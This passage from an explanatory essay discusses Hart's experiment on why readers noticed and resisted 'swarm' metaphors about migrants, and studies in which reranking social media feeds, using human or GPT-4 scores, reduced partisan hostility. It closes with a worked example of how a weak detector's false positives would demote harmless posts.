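Hart's explanation for the missing effect is that readers noticed the language. Asked afterwards what had influenced their answers, 31% of those who read about swarms mentioned the negative wording, compared with 14% of those who read about armies and 2% of those who read the literal text. One objected that immigrants "are PEOPLE and they do not 'swarm'". In earlier experiments with more ordinary metaphors, about strikes and crime, very few readers had mentioned the metaphor, although it had affected their answers. (Hart notes that some other researchers have failed to replicate such effects.)

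On this account, readers can reject an insult more easily than a mild framing. Someone who reads that 200 "rats" are moving into the hotel can object to the word. Readers of the school-run post are left to infer that there is a danger, and people may be slower to question their own inferences. *Representativeness and face-ism* also reports evidence that people with sexist attitudes are less likely to recognise gender bias in search results, so the readers most inclined to accept a stereotype may also be the least likely to notice it.

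The explanation is plausible, but Hart's experiment didn't test it. None of the three versions used a mild metaphor, and Hart leaves that comparison to further research. The water metaphors offer some support, since "waves" of migrants are so conventional that many readers would pass over them. Utych's result is evidence against it, because the disease metaphors persuaded people despite being extreme and frequent. National differences or the choice of metaphor might explain that result.

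Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by randomly assigning people to read the neutral report, the polite school-run post or the abusive post, then asking how dangerous they think asylum seekers are and what influenced their answer. If the polite post influences readers without their noticing, it should raise perceived danger mainly among people who don't mention its wording. Reliably detecting a difference as small as Hart's would take a little over 300 readers per version, but Hart had fewer than 60. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

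### Reranking as a remedy

Before the experiment on X, several of the same researchers tested reranking on a prepared feed in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023). They scored posts by hand for the same eight attitudes and showed different versions of the feed to 1,380 American partisans. Moving high-scoring posts down reduced hostility towards the other party by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an engagement-ranked feed, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Participants didn't rate the experience as worse or see the changes as a threat to free speech. A repeat with 558 people, using GPT-4's scores instead of human ones, found the same 0.25 reduction.

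Reranking has therefore made people feel slightly warmer towards their political opponents, on a test feed and on X, with no statistically significant loss of engagement. On X, however, participants liked 4.15% of the posts they saw when hostile posts were demoted, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and a larger study might confirm a small loss.

The remedy also has a downside for people whose posts the software demotes by mistake. Jia told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from feeds on X because removal might raise concerns about censorship. But the median participant saw 94 posts a day, so participants usually didn't see a post that had dropped 200 places.

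A penalty that heavy requires accurate scores. In Jia and colleagues' test, GPT-4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.75, which is close agreement for this kind of judgement. But a correlation doesn't show how many harmless posts score above the threshold, and stereotyped framing is harder to recognise than partisan hostility.

Suppose 10,000 posts include 100 about asylum seekers, 18 of them stereotyped. A platform uses the weak detector from the earlier examples, which finds half of the stereotyped posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the platform runs the detector only on the 100 posts about asylum seekers, it will demote nine stereotyped posts and about four others. If it runs the detector on all 10,000, it will demote the same nine and about 500 others.

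Even the four matter, because they may well include rebuttals, such as an asylum seeker's reply to the school-run post. If the platform used a gentler penalty, such as moving posts down ten places instead of 200, most readers would still see the reply, but also the school-run post.
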